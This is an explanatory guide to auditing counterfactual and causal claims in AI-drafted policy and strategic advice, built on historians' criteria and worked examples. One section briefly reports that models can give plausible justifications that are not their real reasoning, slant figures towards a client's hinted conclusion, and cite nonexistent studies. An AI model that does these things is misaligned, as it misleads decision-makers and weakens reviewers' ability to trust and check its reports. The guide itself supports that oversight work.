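# How to audit counterfactual claims in AI-written strategic and policy analysis

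## What a counterfactual claim is and why advice depends on it

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened if some past or present fact had been different. *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) describes counterfactuals as "what if" statements, usually about the past. People make such claims in ordinary talk, in history and law, and in the advice that governments and companies act on. For example, a minister might credit a sanction with preventing a war, or a consultant might tell a board that a different decision would have avoided a crisis. AI language models now draft such advice, and the people who approve it need a way to check claims about events that never took place.

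### Antecedent, consequent and baseline

"If Anna had left home ten minutes earlier, she would have caught the train" is a counterfactual claim. The supposed change, leaving earlier, is the antecedent, and the expected result, catching the train, is the consequent. Following Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, Levy (2015) defines a counterfactual in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* as a conditional statement whose antecedent we know to be false, or suppose false for the sake of argument.

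The policy claim "Without the wage subsidy, the region would have lost 4,000 jobs" has the same parts. Its antecedent is the absence of the subsidy, and its consequent is the loss of the jobs. It also needs a baseline, the alternative course of events with which the adviser compares the policy. Without the subsidy, the government might have spent the money on training, cut taxes or repaid debt. Each is a different baseline and may give a different number of jobs, so two advisers can agree on every recorded fact about the subsidy and still disagree about what it achieved.

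A claim can be counterfactual without containing the word "if". "The subsidy created 4,000 jobs" is an example because, as Levy points out, saying that one thing caused another implies that the outcome would probably have been different without the cause.

### One history and three questions

Nobody can watch the same region go through the same years without the subsidy. Levy, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, concludes that a counterfactual cannot be directly tested empirically. Statisticians face the same obstacle because they can observe one person who received a treatment and another who did not, but never the same person in both conditions at once.

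Some historians have rejected such claims for this reason. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games". The complaint, as Levy describes it, is that writers choose their turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what follows, and tend to reach the conclusion they already favoured. Policy advisers can make the same mistakes, but they cannot avoid counterfactuals as a historian might, because recommending one option means comparing it with another. Lebow also argues that factual and counterfactual history differ only in degree. Historians seldom have proof of a motive, so they infer it from a person's goals, past behaviour and constraints. To judge how much Mikhail Gorbachev mattered to the end of the Cold War, a researcher can study the careers and commitments of the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985. Such evidence bears on the links between antecedent and consequent,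 even though the consequent cannot be observed.

Much confusion comes from answering the wrong question. In an invented example, half of 200 firms are growing and half are stagnant, and the growing firms were quicker to apply for a hiring subsidy.

| | Growing firms | Stagnant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Took the subsidy | 80, of which 72 hired | 20, of which 6 hired |
| Did not take it | 20, of which 16 hired | 80, of which 16 hired |

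Of the 100 firms that took the subsidy, 78 hired; of the 100 that did not, 32 hired. The difference of 46 percentage points correctly describes the association between the subsidy and hiring in these records, but it is a poor estimate of the subsidy's effect because growing firms applied more often and would have hired more often anyway.

If the government paid the subsidy to every firm, that would be an intervention, which researchers write as do(X). An intervention sets one variable from outside while the rest of the system responds by its own rules. Suppose that, among both growing and stagnant firms, those that took the subsidy were otherwise like those that did not. The subsidy then raises the share that hire from 80 to 90 per cent among growing firms and from 20 to 30 per cent among stagnant ones. If all 200 firms received it, 120 would hire; if none did, 100 would. The effect is 10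 percentage points, less than a quarter of the association.

The counterfactual question is whether a particular growing firm that took the subsidy and hired would have hired without the money. Suppose that out of 100 growing firms, 90 hire with the subsidy and 80 hire without it. If the subsidy never discourages a firm from hiring, 80 of those 90 would have hired anyway, and the chance that the money made the difference for this firm is 1 in 9. If the subsidy can discourage some firms, for example through its paperwork, the chance could be as high as 2 in 9. No experiment on these firms, however large, would narrow that range by itself, because it would show how many firms hire with and without the subsidy, but never what the same firm does in both cases.

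If X is taking the subsidy and Y is hiring, the association compares P(Y | X) with P(Y | not X), and the intervention compares P(Y | do(X)) with P(Y | do(not X)). The counterfactual is the probability that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both X and Y did occur.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of research on how language models handle causes, makes a related distinction between "What if I do...?" and "What if I had done...?". The first question is for decision support, and the second is for looking back, as when doctors review a clinical decision or engineers analyse a failure. The survey uses "intervention" more loosely than do(X), to mean an action introduced into a situation that a text describes. Advisers easily shift from one question to the other. A press release that credits the subsidy with the hiring at all 78 firms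 presents a count as an effect, since about 68 of the 100 firms that took the money would have hired without it.

### Where advice relies on such claims

Counterfactual claims are most familiar as a way to judge past policies. Levy observes that political leaders defend their decisions by pointing to the disasters that other choices would have brought, and that they also use counterfactuals to distance themselves from failures. In 2006, Hillary Clinton said she would not have voted to authorise force in Iraq if senators had known at the time of the vote what they knew by 2006.

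Some counterfactual judgements rest on a baseline that a reader can inspect. Lebow describes how the historian Jay Winter estimated British losses in the First World War using mortality data from Prudential life insurance policies. Winter combined the tables for 1913 and 1915 in a ratio of roughly two to one to get a peacetime table for 1914, then projected from the previous decade to estimate death rates up to 1918 without a war. He calculated the loss in each age group by subtracting projected deaths from actual deaths. This method works because peacetime death rates move fairly steadily and insurers had recorded many of them. An adviser who writes that a sanction prevented a war has no comparable records from which to project what would have happened without the sanction.

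Advice also depends on counterfactuals when it draws lessons from a failure. After Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was arrested for spying for the Soviet Union, the agency asked counterintelligence experts how it might have caught him sooner. They imagined a series of procedures and asked which of them would have exposed him. Lebow credits the inquiry with some precision because the experts knew a great deal about Ames's habits and how his Soviet handlers worked. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, calls counterfactual forecasts the foundation for lessons about what to do in future. It also reports a finding from several disciplines that the best practices people derive from experience are generally ineffective. One reason is that people who have experienced only the failure must imagine what would have succeeded.

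The standard lesson of the 1930s combines a well-established fact, that appeasement failed to stop Hitler, with a counterfactual claim, that firmness would have stopped him. Historians have had to consult German documents to find out how late, if ever, firmness might have worked.

Advisers also compare options with doing nothing. Before the government chooses, the predicted outcome of every option is a forecast. Afterwards, events can test only the forecast for the option it took. The forecasts for the rejected options, including inaction if it was rejected, become counterfactuals that no later event will settle. Because rivals, markets and other agencies keep acting whatever the government decides, advisers need to describe what would happen under "doing nothing" before they can compare a policy with it.

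### The belief about Kennedy's resolve

A wrong counterfactual can do harm for years before anyone has the evidence to challenge it. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. According to Lebow, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev had sent them because he doubted the president's resolve, and that he would not have sent them if Kennedy had been firmer over Berlin or during the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. On that view, Kennedy had to force the missiles out or face a more serious challenge in Berlin later.

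Former officials and many scholars repeated the claim after the crisis. Lebow writes that no evidence supported it, but that it became conventional wisdom and helped shape later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era, more than twenty years later, suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He feared that Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba and would use the navy to stop any ship carrying missiles to deter that invasion, so he sent them secretly. On this reading, a tougher Kennedy would have given Khrushchev more reason to act as he did, and the policy lesson reverses.

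The correction also has limits. It rests largely on research by Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who searched archives in four countries but found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of the key decisions. They suspect that Khrushchev never ranked his own aims clearly. Lebow's remark about Vietnam, which he makes in passing, is itself a counterfactual claim because it implies that American policy would have been different without the belief. Even so, the episode should worry an adviser. Experienced people acted on a claim about an unobserved alternative without good evidence for it, and their confidence was no guide to whether it was true.

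### When a model writes the advice

Governments and consultancies already use language models for this work. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that nobody took part in the writing. Ellis said that the AI "coworkers" planned for the agency's analysts would help draft key judgments but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because key judgments are the conclusions a busy reader is most likely to take away.

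Civil servants also increasingly use models to read policy documents. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) applied four methods of doing this to 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. They treat the choice as a governance decision because it shapes the evidence a government will act on.

Among consultancies, the best-known cases involve Deloitte. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the firm advised a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors and cited several nonexistent studies, attributed to real researchers. The province's watchdog has since said that it cannot investigate (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund for an AI-aided report on universities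 that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). A reader can expose these errors by searching for the study or redoing the sum, but cannot look up how many nurses a province would have had under a different policy.

Human advisers also make bad counterfactual claims, as Kennedy's did. When a model writes the analysis, the reviewer's situation changes, most obviously because there are more claims to check. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time and that AI could help draft in five (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). He said 1.5 million people in the department used AI daily, up from 80,000 users the previous December. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026)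 gives a newer figure for the department's own AI platform. Michael's hours are an illustration, not a measurement, and much of this use is routine paperwork. Still, at that rate the staff time that once produced one draft would produce forty. The department expects staff to review AI drafts, according to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* (2026), but checking a counterfactual claim takes as long as it did before.

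Fluency is a subtler problem. A vague or halting passage by a human author is often a sign of a weak argument, but a model can write as smoothly about an alternative history it has no grounds for as about one the evidence supports. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which GPT models reported causes where there were none, yet explained causal relations completely and in detail.

The reasons a model gives may also not be the real ones. When a reviewer asks why the region would have lost 4,000 jobs, the model generates a new answer, which may describe how it reached the figure or may be a plausible justification for a figure that came from elsewhere, such as a hint in the request about the conclusion the client wanted. Human advisers rationalise too, but a reviewer can check their account against notes, drafts and the memories of colleagues who were in the meeting. *AI's growing role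 in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

The overseer therefore starts an audit by finding the counterfactual claims, stating each one exactly, and testing it by historians' criteria and, where comparison cases exist, by statistical estimation. The overseer then checks for errors that researchers have measured in models and for signs that the argument was slanted towards a conclusion. After that, the overseer questions the model again in different ways and scores it on questions whose answers can be known.

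## Find the counterfactual claims and state them exactly

An adviser can make many counterfactual claims without writing "what if". Here is an invented draft for a city council: "Speed cameras prevented 70 serious road injuries last year, where the leaflet campaign had failed. A national grant saved the scheme. The council should extend the cameras to the suburbs." To check this advice, someone first has to find the counterfactual claims in it and write each one out in full.

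### Claims without an "if"

"Prevented" implies that 70 more people would have been badly hurt without the cameras, and "saved" implies that the scheme would have closed without the grant. "Failed" could mean only that injuries did not fall after the campaign, or it could mean that they would have been just as high without it. Records can settle only the first of these claims. "Enabled" needs the same scrutiny, as does any sentence that assigns credit or blame, such as "the mayor's delay cost lives".

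Searching a draft for the word "cause" finds few of these claims, because writers usually express them with ordinary verbs. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (García-Corral, 2025) gives the example "Recent policy implementations increased housing costs", where "increased" means that the policies caused costs to be higher. In the 200 veterinary studies that *Watch your language* covers, 50 titles or abstracts used "increases" or "decreases" outside the statement of aims, and only 3 used "caused" or "consequence of". A search list should therefore start with verbs of change, such as "raise", "cut", "influence" and "contribute to".

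Cautious wording can also hide a causal claim. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, counts "risk factor" as an implicit causal term when researchers discuss the factor as a target for action. By the same test, an adviser who writes that dark streets are "linked to" injuries and then recommends street lamps is claiming that lamps would reduce injuries. Hedging does little to make readers more cautious. In the experiments in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants judged policy recommendations to be at least as well supported when a study's abstract used ambiguous statistical language as when it used plain causal language. If a recommendation depends on a causal claim, the reviewer should state that claim in causal language.

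Some counterfactual claims are never stated, so a reviewer has to find them by starting from the recommendation and asking what must be true for it to make sense. Noel Hendrickson, a philosopher who taught reasoning methods to future intelligence analysts, argues in the U.S. Army War College's *Counterfactual Reasoning* (2008) that every strategic recommendation rests on counterfactuals, most of them unstated. Hendrickson uses "counterfactual" for future possibilities as well as past ones. For example, strategists who advise the United States to go beyond economic sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme are assuming that Iran would not change course under sanctions alone, would eventually get weapons technology if it carried on, and would then do something harmful with it. They are also assuming that the options they don't mention would work less well.

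Software can help with a first pass. García-Corral trained a language model on news headlines about the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and it found about 86 per cent of the causal headlines in a test set. But the labellers counted a headline as causal only if it stated both the cause and the effect, so the model would miss a line like "The scheme has been a success". *EconCausal* (2025) includes a prompt for listing every claim that one variable changes another, with pronouns and acronyms replaced by the full variable. The replacement step is worth copying, but the prompt also excludes purely theoretical conjectures, and an overseer should delete that line because the audit is meant to find conjectures. Tools that turn text into causal graphs, as in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery* (2026), help more with finding missing steps than with finding claims.

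### A form for each claim

The reviewer then fills in the same seven entries for every claim. For the claim that cameras prevented 70 injuries, the form might look like this:

| Entry | Speed-camera claim |
|---|---|
| Antecedent | The city does not install cameras in January 2024 |
| How it could have come about | The council, which approved the cameras by 12 votes to 11, rejects them and leaves the money unspent |
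| Consequent | 500 serious injuries instead of 430 |
| Date | The whole of 2025 |
| Mechanism | Drivers go faster on the camera roads and crash more often |
| Probability | Missing from the draft; ask for a range and the chance that the true figure lies in it |
| Baseline | The 2023 total of 500, carried forward unchanged |

The draft contained little more than the antecedent and a difference of 70. The reviewer should mark which entries come from the draft and which are additions, because a reviewer who is trying to help can easily turn a vague claim into a good one and then approve something the adviser never wrote.

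Reviewers are most likely to skip the entry on how the antecedent could have come about. Hendrickson calls this the back-story and considers it one of the two main problems of counterfactual reasoning. Iran might develop nuclear weapons alone, with a foreign government's help or with stolen materials, and with or without serious UN sanctions in place. An Iran that had defied sanctions would probably have different intentions from one that never faced them, so a forecast of what it would do next depends on the back-story. In the camera example, a council that had lost its budget might have cut police patrols as well as the cameras, and injuries would have risen for both reasons.

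Hendrickson prefers back-stories that are short, begin with a probable event and need few separate changes to history. Under this rule, the back-story that does better on more of these criteria is chosen. The rule is quick to apply but can mislead, because a small advantage on two criteria outweighs a large disadvantage on the third.

Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks the worry about a counterfactual's back-story is overrated. Virmajoki ate oatmeal for breakfast and asks what would have happened if there had been none in the kitchen. The answer seems to depend on why the oatmeal was missing. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, Virmajoki would have had bread. Virmajoki imagines the oatmeal gone and everything else in place, since "what if there had been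 no oatmeal?" is a different question from "what would have happened in the likeliest circumstances without oatmeal?". This approach is right for a claim about what the cameras themselves did. But a council that wants to know what the city would have been like if the vote had gone the other way is asking about the likeliest circumstances, so it needs the back-story. The form should show which question the claim answers.

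The date matters because other events happen between the antecedent and the consequent, and deciding which of them to assume is Hendrickson's other main problem. An analyst considering a nuclear-armed Iran ten years on will have forecasts for those years that assumed no Iranian bomb. Hendrickson keeps a forecast event if the antecedent doesn't make it less likely, or if it remains likely anyway. A forecast about American trade with Canada can probably stay, but one about American relations with Iraq needs reworking.

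A number is better than a verb such as "would" or "might" for the probability entry. Philosophers commonly reserve "would" for what is certain given the antecedent, and use "might" for anything possible. Hendrickson finds this inadequate for intelligence work because too few outcomes of interest are certain and too many are possible. He proposes "would" for outcomes whose probability an analyst can reasonably estimate, and "might" for those where the analyst knows only that the probability is above zero. By that definition, an analyst could say that an outcome with a well-supported 5 per cent chance "would" happen, and few readers would guess that the chance was so low. Hendrickson also asks analysts to attach an estimate to every "would", and that estimate is more useful than the verb. He argues for these rules but does not test whether analysts who follow them reach better judgements.

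### Sixteen claims about Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914, a conspirator in Sarajevo threw a bomb at the car of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, but failed to kill him. Gavrilo Princip shot him dead later that day, and within six weeks the great powers of Europe were at war. Levy shows that the claim "Without the assassination there would have been no war" leaves a lot open, even though it sounds exact.

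The archduke would have survived if Princip had fired and missed, if he had killed only Sophie, if he had never fired after the bomb failed, or if there had been no plot at all. Levy argues that the differences between these scenarios would have affected Austria-Hungary's response and the likelihood of war. A missed shot would have left the government in Vienna with two attempts on the heir's life in one day. Sophie's death would have given it a murder to avenge and a grieving heir. With only the failed bomb, it would have had a weaker case for punishing Serbia, and with no plot it would have had no new grievance.

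"No war" is just as vague. It can mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either in the summer of 1914 or over the next several years. Combining the four antecedents with these four consequents gives sixteen claims, which need different evidence. A historian might show from diplomatic papers that Vienna would have had no pretext for attacking Serbia that July. This would support the claim that there would have been no local war that summer, but would barely support the claim that Europe would have stayed at peace until 1918. When a model writes that an incident "led to" a crisis, the reviewer should ask which version of the incident is missing in the imagined alternative, which crisis would have been avoided, and until what date.

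### Necessary, sufficient or more likely

Two people can agree on the antecedent and consequent and still disagree about the link between them. Suppose the draft credits the cameras with bringing injuries below 450. This could mean that the cameras were necessary, so injuries would have stayed at 450 or more without them. It could also mean that they were sufficient, so they were enough to produce that result under the conditions in that city. The weakest reading is that they made a total below 450 more likely.

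To test necessity, the reviewer looks for other routes to the same result. If the police were ready to double their patrols should the council reject the cameras, the claim is doubtful. Levy notes that only counterfactual analysis can provide evidence about a necessary condition in a particular case. To test sufficiency, the reviewer looks for similar cities that installed cameras but had no such fall in injuries. A claim that the cameras were sufficient doesn't imply that injuries would have stayed high without them, because something else might also have been enough. One city where cameras did not work cannot refute a claim about probability, so the reviewer needs rates from many comparable places with and without cameras, adjusted for confounders, the factors that influence both the choice to install cameras and the number of injuries.

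Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, turn necessity and sufficiency into procedures. Their computer model analyses scenes in which billiard ball A knocks a target ball through a gate. To test whether A was necessary, the model removes it and simulates the scene many times, with small random errors. In one unclear case the result changed in 76 per cent of the simulations, so necessity comes in degrees. To test whether A was sufficient, the model removes the rival causes and then checks whether A makes the difference. If A knocks the target through the gate just before another ball would have done the same, A was sufficient but unnecessary. Likewise, a bank's rescue of a shipyard is sufficient but unnecessary if the state would have stepped in the next day. A policy reviewer can apply the same two tests but, without a physics simulator, will have to estimate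 the percentages by judgement.

The draft's verb will not settle which claim the adviser is making. Lauer and Nadathur (2019) argue that "cause" asserts necessity and "make" asserts sufficiency, while Beller and Gerstenberg describe a psychological theory that treats a cause as sufficient but not necessary. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, raters trained in causal inference compared the wording of diabetes guidelines with that of the studies behind them. Even with clear criteria, they often disagreed with each other, especially about how strong a causal claim was.

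It is more useful to ask how strong a claim the advice needs. A proposal to extend the cameras usually needs only the probabilistic claim that cameras make injuries less likely, because that is enough for the council to gain on average. Credit or blame for a particular outcome usually needs a claim close to necessity. The hiring subsidy in the previous section may be worth paying because it raised the hiring rate, yet about eight in nine of the subsidised growing firms that hired would probably have hired without it.

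### How the baseline changes the verdict

The draft's figure of 70 comes from subtracting last year's 430 injuries from the 500 in 2023, the year before the cameras were installed. The draft gives no reason for using 2023 as the comparison. Suppose that injuries had been falling by 20 a year because of police patrols, which ended in 2023, and that traffic has grown since. Suppose also that the council could have spent the same money on road humps.

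| Baseline for 2025 | Injuries expected | Result with cameras (430) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2023 | 500 | 70 fewer |
| No action | 520 | 90 fewer |
| Earlier trend | 460 | 30 fewer |
| Next-best policy, road humps | 410 | 20 more |

The cameras look excellent compared with no action, modest compared with the trend and poor compared with road humps, and the arithmetic is correct in all three comparisons. The trend and the no-action figure both estimate injuries in a city with neither cameras nor a substitute. To choose between them, the reviewer has to find out why injuries were falling. Here the trend is the worse estimate because the patrols that produced it had stopped. If they had continued and traffic had stayed the same, 460 would have been a reasonable estimate for no action.

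Comparing the cameras with no action shows whether they did any good, which matters if someone proposes to scrap them and save the money. For a council deciding how to spend a fixed road-safety budget, the right baseline is the next-best policy, road humps, and the cameras do worse than that. An adviser may pick a flattering baseline on purpose, but a careless adviser can mislead the council just as much by not stating the baseline. The reviewer should ask for figures comparing the cameras with every option that was open to the council, including doing nothing.

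### Too much detail

Every detail added to make a scenario more exact also makes it less probable. Suppose a model explains in four steps how the city would have fared without cameras, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the whole story is more likely to be wrong than right even though each step is likely. Levy makes the same point about detailed antecedents and long causal chains, and recommends a moderate degree of specificity.

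A chain of counterfactual claims can also lead to a false conclusion even when each claim is true on its own. Hendrickson's example is Reinhard Gehlen, who helped to lead Nazi intelligence on the Eastern Front and later worked for West German intelligence against the Soviet Union. If Gehlen had not been a Nazi, he would not have had the wartime job, and if he had not had that job, he would not have gone on to support NATO's operations. But if he had never been a Nazi, he might easily have supported NATO. The second claim assumes he was still a Nazi, because the most likely way for him to miss the wartime job is to remain a Nazi and do something else. When a draft reasons that A would have led to B and B to C, the reviewer must judge the step to C in the world where A brought about B.

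A counterfactual claim should be exact about whatever the recommendation depends on and leave the rest open. "Without cameras, injuries in 2025 would have been between 460 and 540" is better than "exactly 500", and much better than an account of which junctions the crashes would have happened at. A claim can also be too vague. "Injuries would have been higher" is probably true, but it would be true even if the cameras had prevented only one injury, which would hardly justify their cost.

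### Which claims to check first

A long report may contain dozens of claims, and an overseer will not have time to check them all. The best way to rank them is to suppose each one is false and rewrite the recommendation. In the Iran example, the case for going further depends on the claim that sanctions alone would not have changed Iran's course, so that claim ranks highest. Claims that would change only the timing or scale of the advice if they were false rank lower, and those that would change nothing can wait.

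Suppose the council will extend the cameras if they prevent at least 25 injuries a year compared with no action, and if no other measure would prevent more for the same money. Even if the true no-action figure is 460 rather than 520, the cameras still prevent 30 injuries and the recommendation holds. But if road humps would have cut injuries to 410 for the same money, the council should build humps instead. The comparison with humps is therefore the highest priority, although the draft never mentions them. The claim that a national grant saved the scheme is the lowest priority, unless the extension also needs a grant.

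When several claims affect the advice about equally, the reviewer should start with the most doubtful. Claims that share a source should be tested together. If the estimates for no action and for road humps both come from one traffic model, an error in that model could make both wrong, and assuming that only one is wrong at a time would understate how much the advice depends on the model.

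## Test the claim by historians' criteria

Once a claim is exact, the reviewer can judge whether it is plausible. The reviewer can check a claim about speed cameras against records from other cities, but a particular war or summit has no set of comparable cases. Historians and political scientists have developed criteria for such events, which test a counterfactual by its logic and by what is known about the people involved.

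The method goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1905 that scholars have to construct unreal causal relations to find the real ones. They imagine that one condition of an event had been different and work out whether the event would still have happened. E. H. Carr's charge that such exercises are parlour games is partly fair if nothing limits what a writer may imagine. But Carr made counterfactual claims too. Lebow points out that Carr's history of the Soviet Union treats Stalin as having hijacked the revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

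*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 2020, first published in 1996) proposed criteria to supply the missing limits. Lebow revised them in 2000 and returned to them in a 2010 book, and Levy expanded the list to eight in 2015. The seven-entry form already covers the first criterion, clarity. The other seven test what the reviewer has written on the form. Lebow expects such criteria to weed out poor counterfactuals, but not to prove the rest true.

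### Minimal rewrite

The antecedent should change as little of actual history as possible. If an adviser changes five things at once, nobody can tell which one would have produced the result. The reviewer therefore asks how close the antecedent came to happening and how much history would have to change for it to come true.

An Al Gore victory in the 2000 US presidential election passes the test easily, because it depends on only a few incompletely punched ballots in Florida. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 fails, because whatever could have produced it would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. Levy adds that the best antecedents were more likely beforehand than what actually happened. For example, the plot to kill Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed.

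A counterfactual that makes only a small change can also fail. Blaise Pascal suggested that Roman history might have been different if Cleopatra had had an ugly nose, but Lebow objects that there is no particular reason why she should have had one. Lebow also doubts the claim that prompt public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Towns would have had to believe that people could influence the spread of disease, and to restrict travel and trade against their merchants' wishes. Advice that begins "If the regulator had acted in time" often has the same weakness, so the reviewer should find out what the regulator knew and whether it had the power to act.

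When the antecedent is a different decision, Levy asks why the leaders did not take it. Having them choose it is a small rewrite of history if they overlooked the option because a message went astray in an office that normally worked well. The rewrite is large if they ignored the option because they could not afford it or feared the reaction at home, since their reasons would have to change too. The historian Niall Ferguson argued that Germany might have averted the First World War by adopting General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to its army. But Ferguson also writes that higher military spending was "politically impossible" that year, and Lebow thinks this admission ruins the argument.

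Ferguson's rule is to consider only alternatives that people at the time thought about and recorded. Lebow objects that this excludes every accident, impulse and oversight, and Levy adds that some records are lost. In *Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017), Ferguson replies by asking how else anyone could know which options people contemplated. That is a fair answer for deliberate decisions, but it doesn't help with accidents, which nobody contemplates in advance. For a claim about a government's choice, the best evidence is a minute or memo that shows ministers weighing the other option.

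The historian Paul Schroeder doubts that the rule can explain anything important, because a major change alters too much and a minor one too little. The Times Higher Education review of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* makes a related objection, accepting that chance decides the fate of individuals but arguing that Europe's rush into war was much less open to chance. Levy replies that close elections and battles can have very large consequences. He adds that historians also learn something when a different leader or decision would have made little difference. Schroeder prefers to start from the outcome and ask what it would have taken to avoid it. For the First World War, he concludes that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult.

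Another historian, Francis Gavin, warns that the method can favour accidents and individuals because they are easy to change in a thought experiment. In policy advice, "if the minister had signed the order in March" passes the test, while "if the country had built enough houses for thirty years" fails it, although the housing shortage may explain more. A structural claim that fails may still be true, but the adviser has to test it by comparing places or periods, not by imagining one case.

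### Cotenability

Every counterfactual needs supporting assumptions about what else would change and what would stay the same. These assumptions are cotenable if they can all hold together. To check this, the reviewer lists them, including the unstated ones, and looks for conflicts.

The standard example is the economic historian Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways, which argued that the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without them. Fogel argued that canals would have expanded and that people would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the technology to build cars could also have built railways. Fogel's supporting assumption therefore makes possible the railways that his antecedent removes. Levy mentions that the argument could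 be repaired by supposing that laws, financial rules or political pressure blocked railways but not the alternatives. The claim would then be about a country that had banned railways, and the adviser would have to say so. Elster's objection does not affect Fogel's argument about canals.

A conflict can be harder to see when the same assumption affects two events. For example, an analyst might reasonably claim that if Richard Nixon had won the close election of 1960, he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. But Lebow points out that a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in, and so no missiles for Nixon to bomb.

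Writers also make this mistake when they remove a fact but keep later events that depended on it. The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons made little difference to the Cold War, and went through postwar history as it actually happened, including the Cuban missile crisis. Lebow asks why Khrushchev would have sent conventional missiles to Cuba, since they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one.

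Policy advisers can contradict themselves in the same way. An adviser might claim that without a wage subsidy, thousands of people would have lost their jobs and the treasury would have saved the full cost of the subsidy. But the treasury would have spent some of that money on unemployment benefit for the people who lost their jobs.

### Consistency with established generalisations

Nobody can observe the step from antecedent to consequent, so it has to rest on general knowledge about how people, markets or states behave. The reviewer asks the adviser which generalisation supports each step and where else it has held. Tetlock and Belkin call the second requirement projectability, meaning that the generalisation must be able to predict cases not yet observed. A rule invented to fit one case doesn't meet this requirement, because it only restates the claim.

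The claim that a different leader would have mattered has some support of this kind. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones, arguing that luck largely decides which succeed. They found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not. The finding supports the general idea that leaders matter, but it doesn't show what a particular leader would have done. Ferguson's claim about Ludendorff's plan has less support. It assumes that a stronger Germany would have been more restrained, and Lebow finds no grounds for this. He thinks it at least as likely that a larger army would have made German leaders more confident of victory and keener to fight.

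Scholars disagree about how strict this criterion should be. The psychologist Robyn Dawes would accept a counterfactual only if statistical evidence supports it. Levy considers this too strict because political scientists have few well-established laws. He accepts generalisations that hold only under certain conditions, different theories for different steps, and documents that show what leaders intended to do. Ferguson would drop the criterion because he knows of no well-established generalisations in history. Elman and colleagues note that Levy largely agrees that such generalisations are scarce, which is why he does not require a law.

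Lebow goes further, arguing that rules tying counterfactuals to theory are mostly unworkable or would exclude some of the most valuable uses of counterfactuals. Most theories of international relations concern large structures, such as the balance of power or whether states are democracies, which a minimal rewrite of history can rarely change. Assassinations, illnesses and missed messages are easy to change, but no theory of politics covers them. An adviser who strictly follows both rules, minimal change and consistency with theory, may therefore find no counterfactual that satisfies them. Lebow accepts antecedents that come from outside theory. Epidemiologists, for example, put arbitrary values for the virulence of HIV into their models to find out which medical and social measures would slow its spread.

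Lebow's eight criteria are clarity, cotenability, supporting changes that do not undercut the antecedent, few changes to history, references to the theories or findings behind each step, attention to the low probability of long chains, attention to side effects, and attention to later events that could undo the result. To meet the fifth, writers need only show what their reasoning is based on, so that readers can judge it. That is enough for opening minds, which Lebow values more than testing theories. When a government is about to spend money based on a claim, the reviewer should follow Levy and ask whether the generalisation behind it has held elsewhere.

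A generalisation that looks statistical may still be weak. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined the data sets that scholars used to test deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by threatening to respond. They concluded that ideology influenced which cases the compilers included and which they counted as Western successes. If a draft claims that "deterrence usually works", the reviewer should find out who counted the successes and how.

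### Historical accuracy

The imagined world starts out the same as the real one, apart from the antecedent and anything needed to bring it about. The reviewer checks whether the adviser has the facts right at the point where the two histories separate, and whether any important facts are missing.

Many people believe that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Gore had been president. Scholars had long debated how much George W. Bush's beliefs mattered, but few had thought of studying Gore's. The political scientist Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs and personality, his likely advisers' views, public opinion, American intelligence failures, and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein and allied leaders. He concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Levy calls the study widely praised but contested, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it shows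 which facts the claim depends on.

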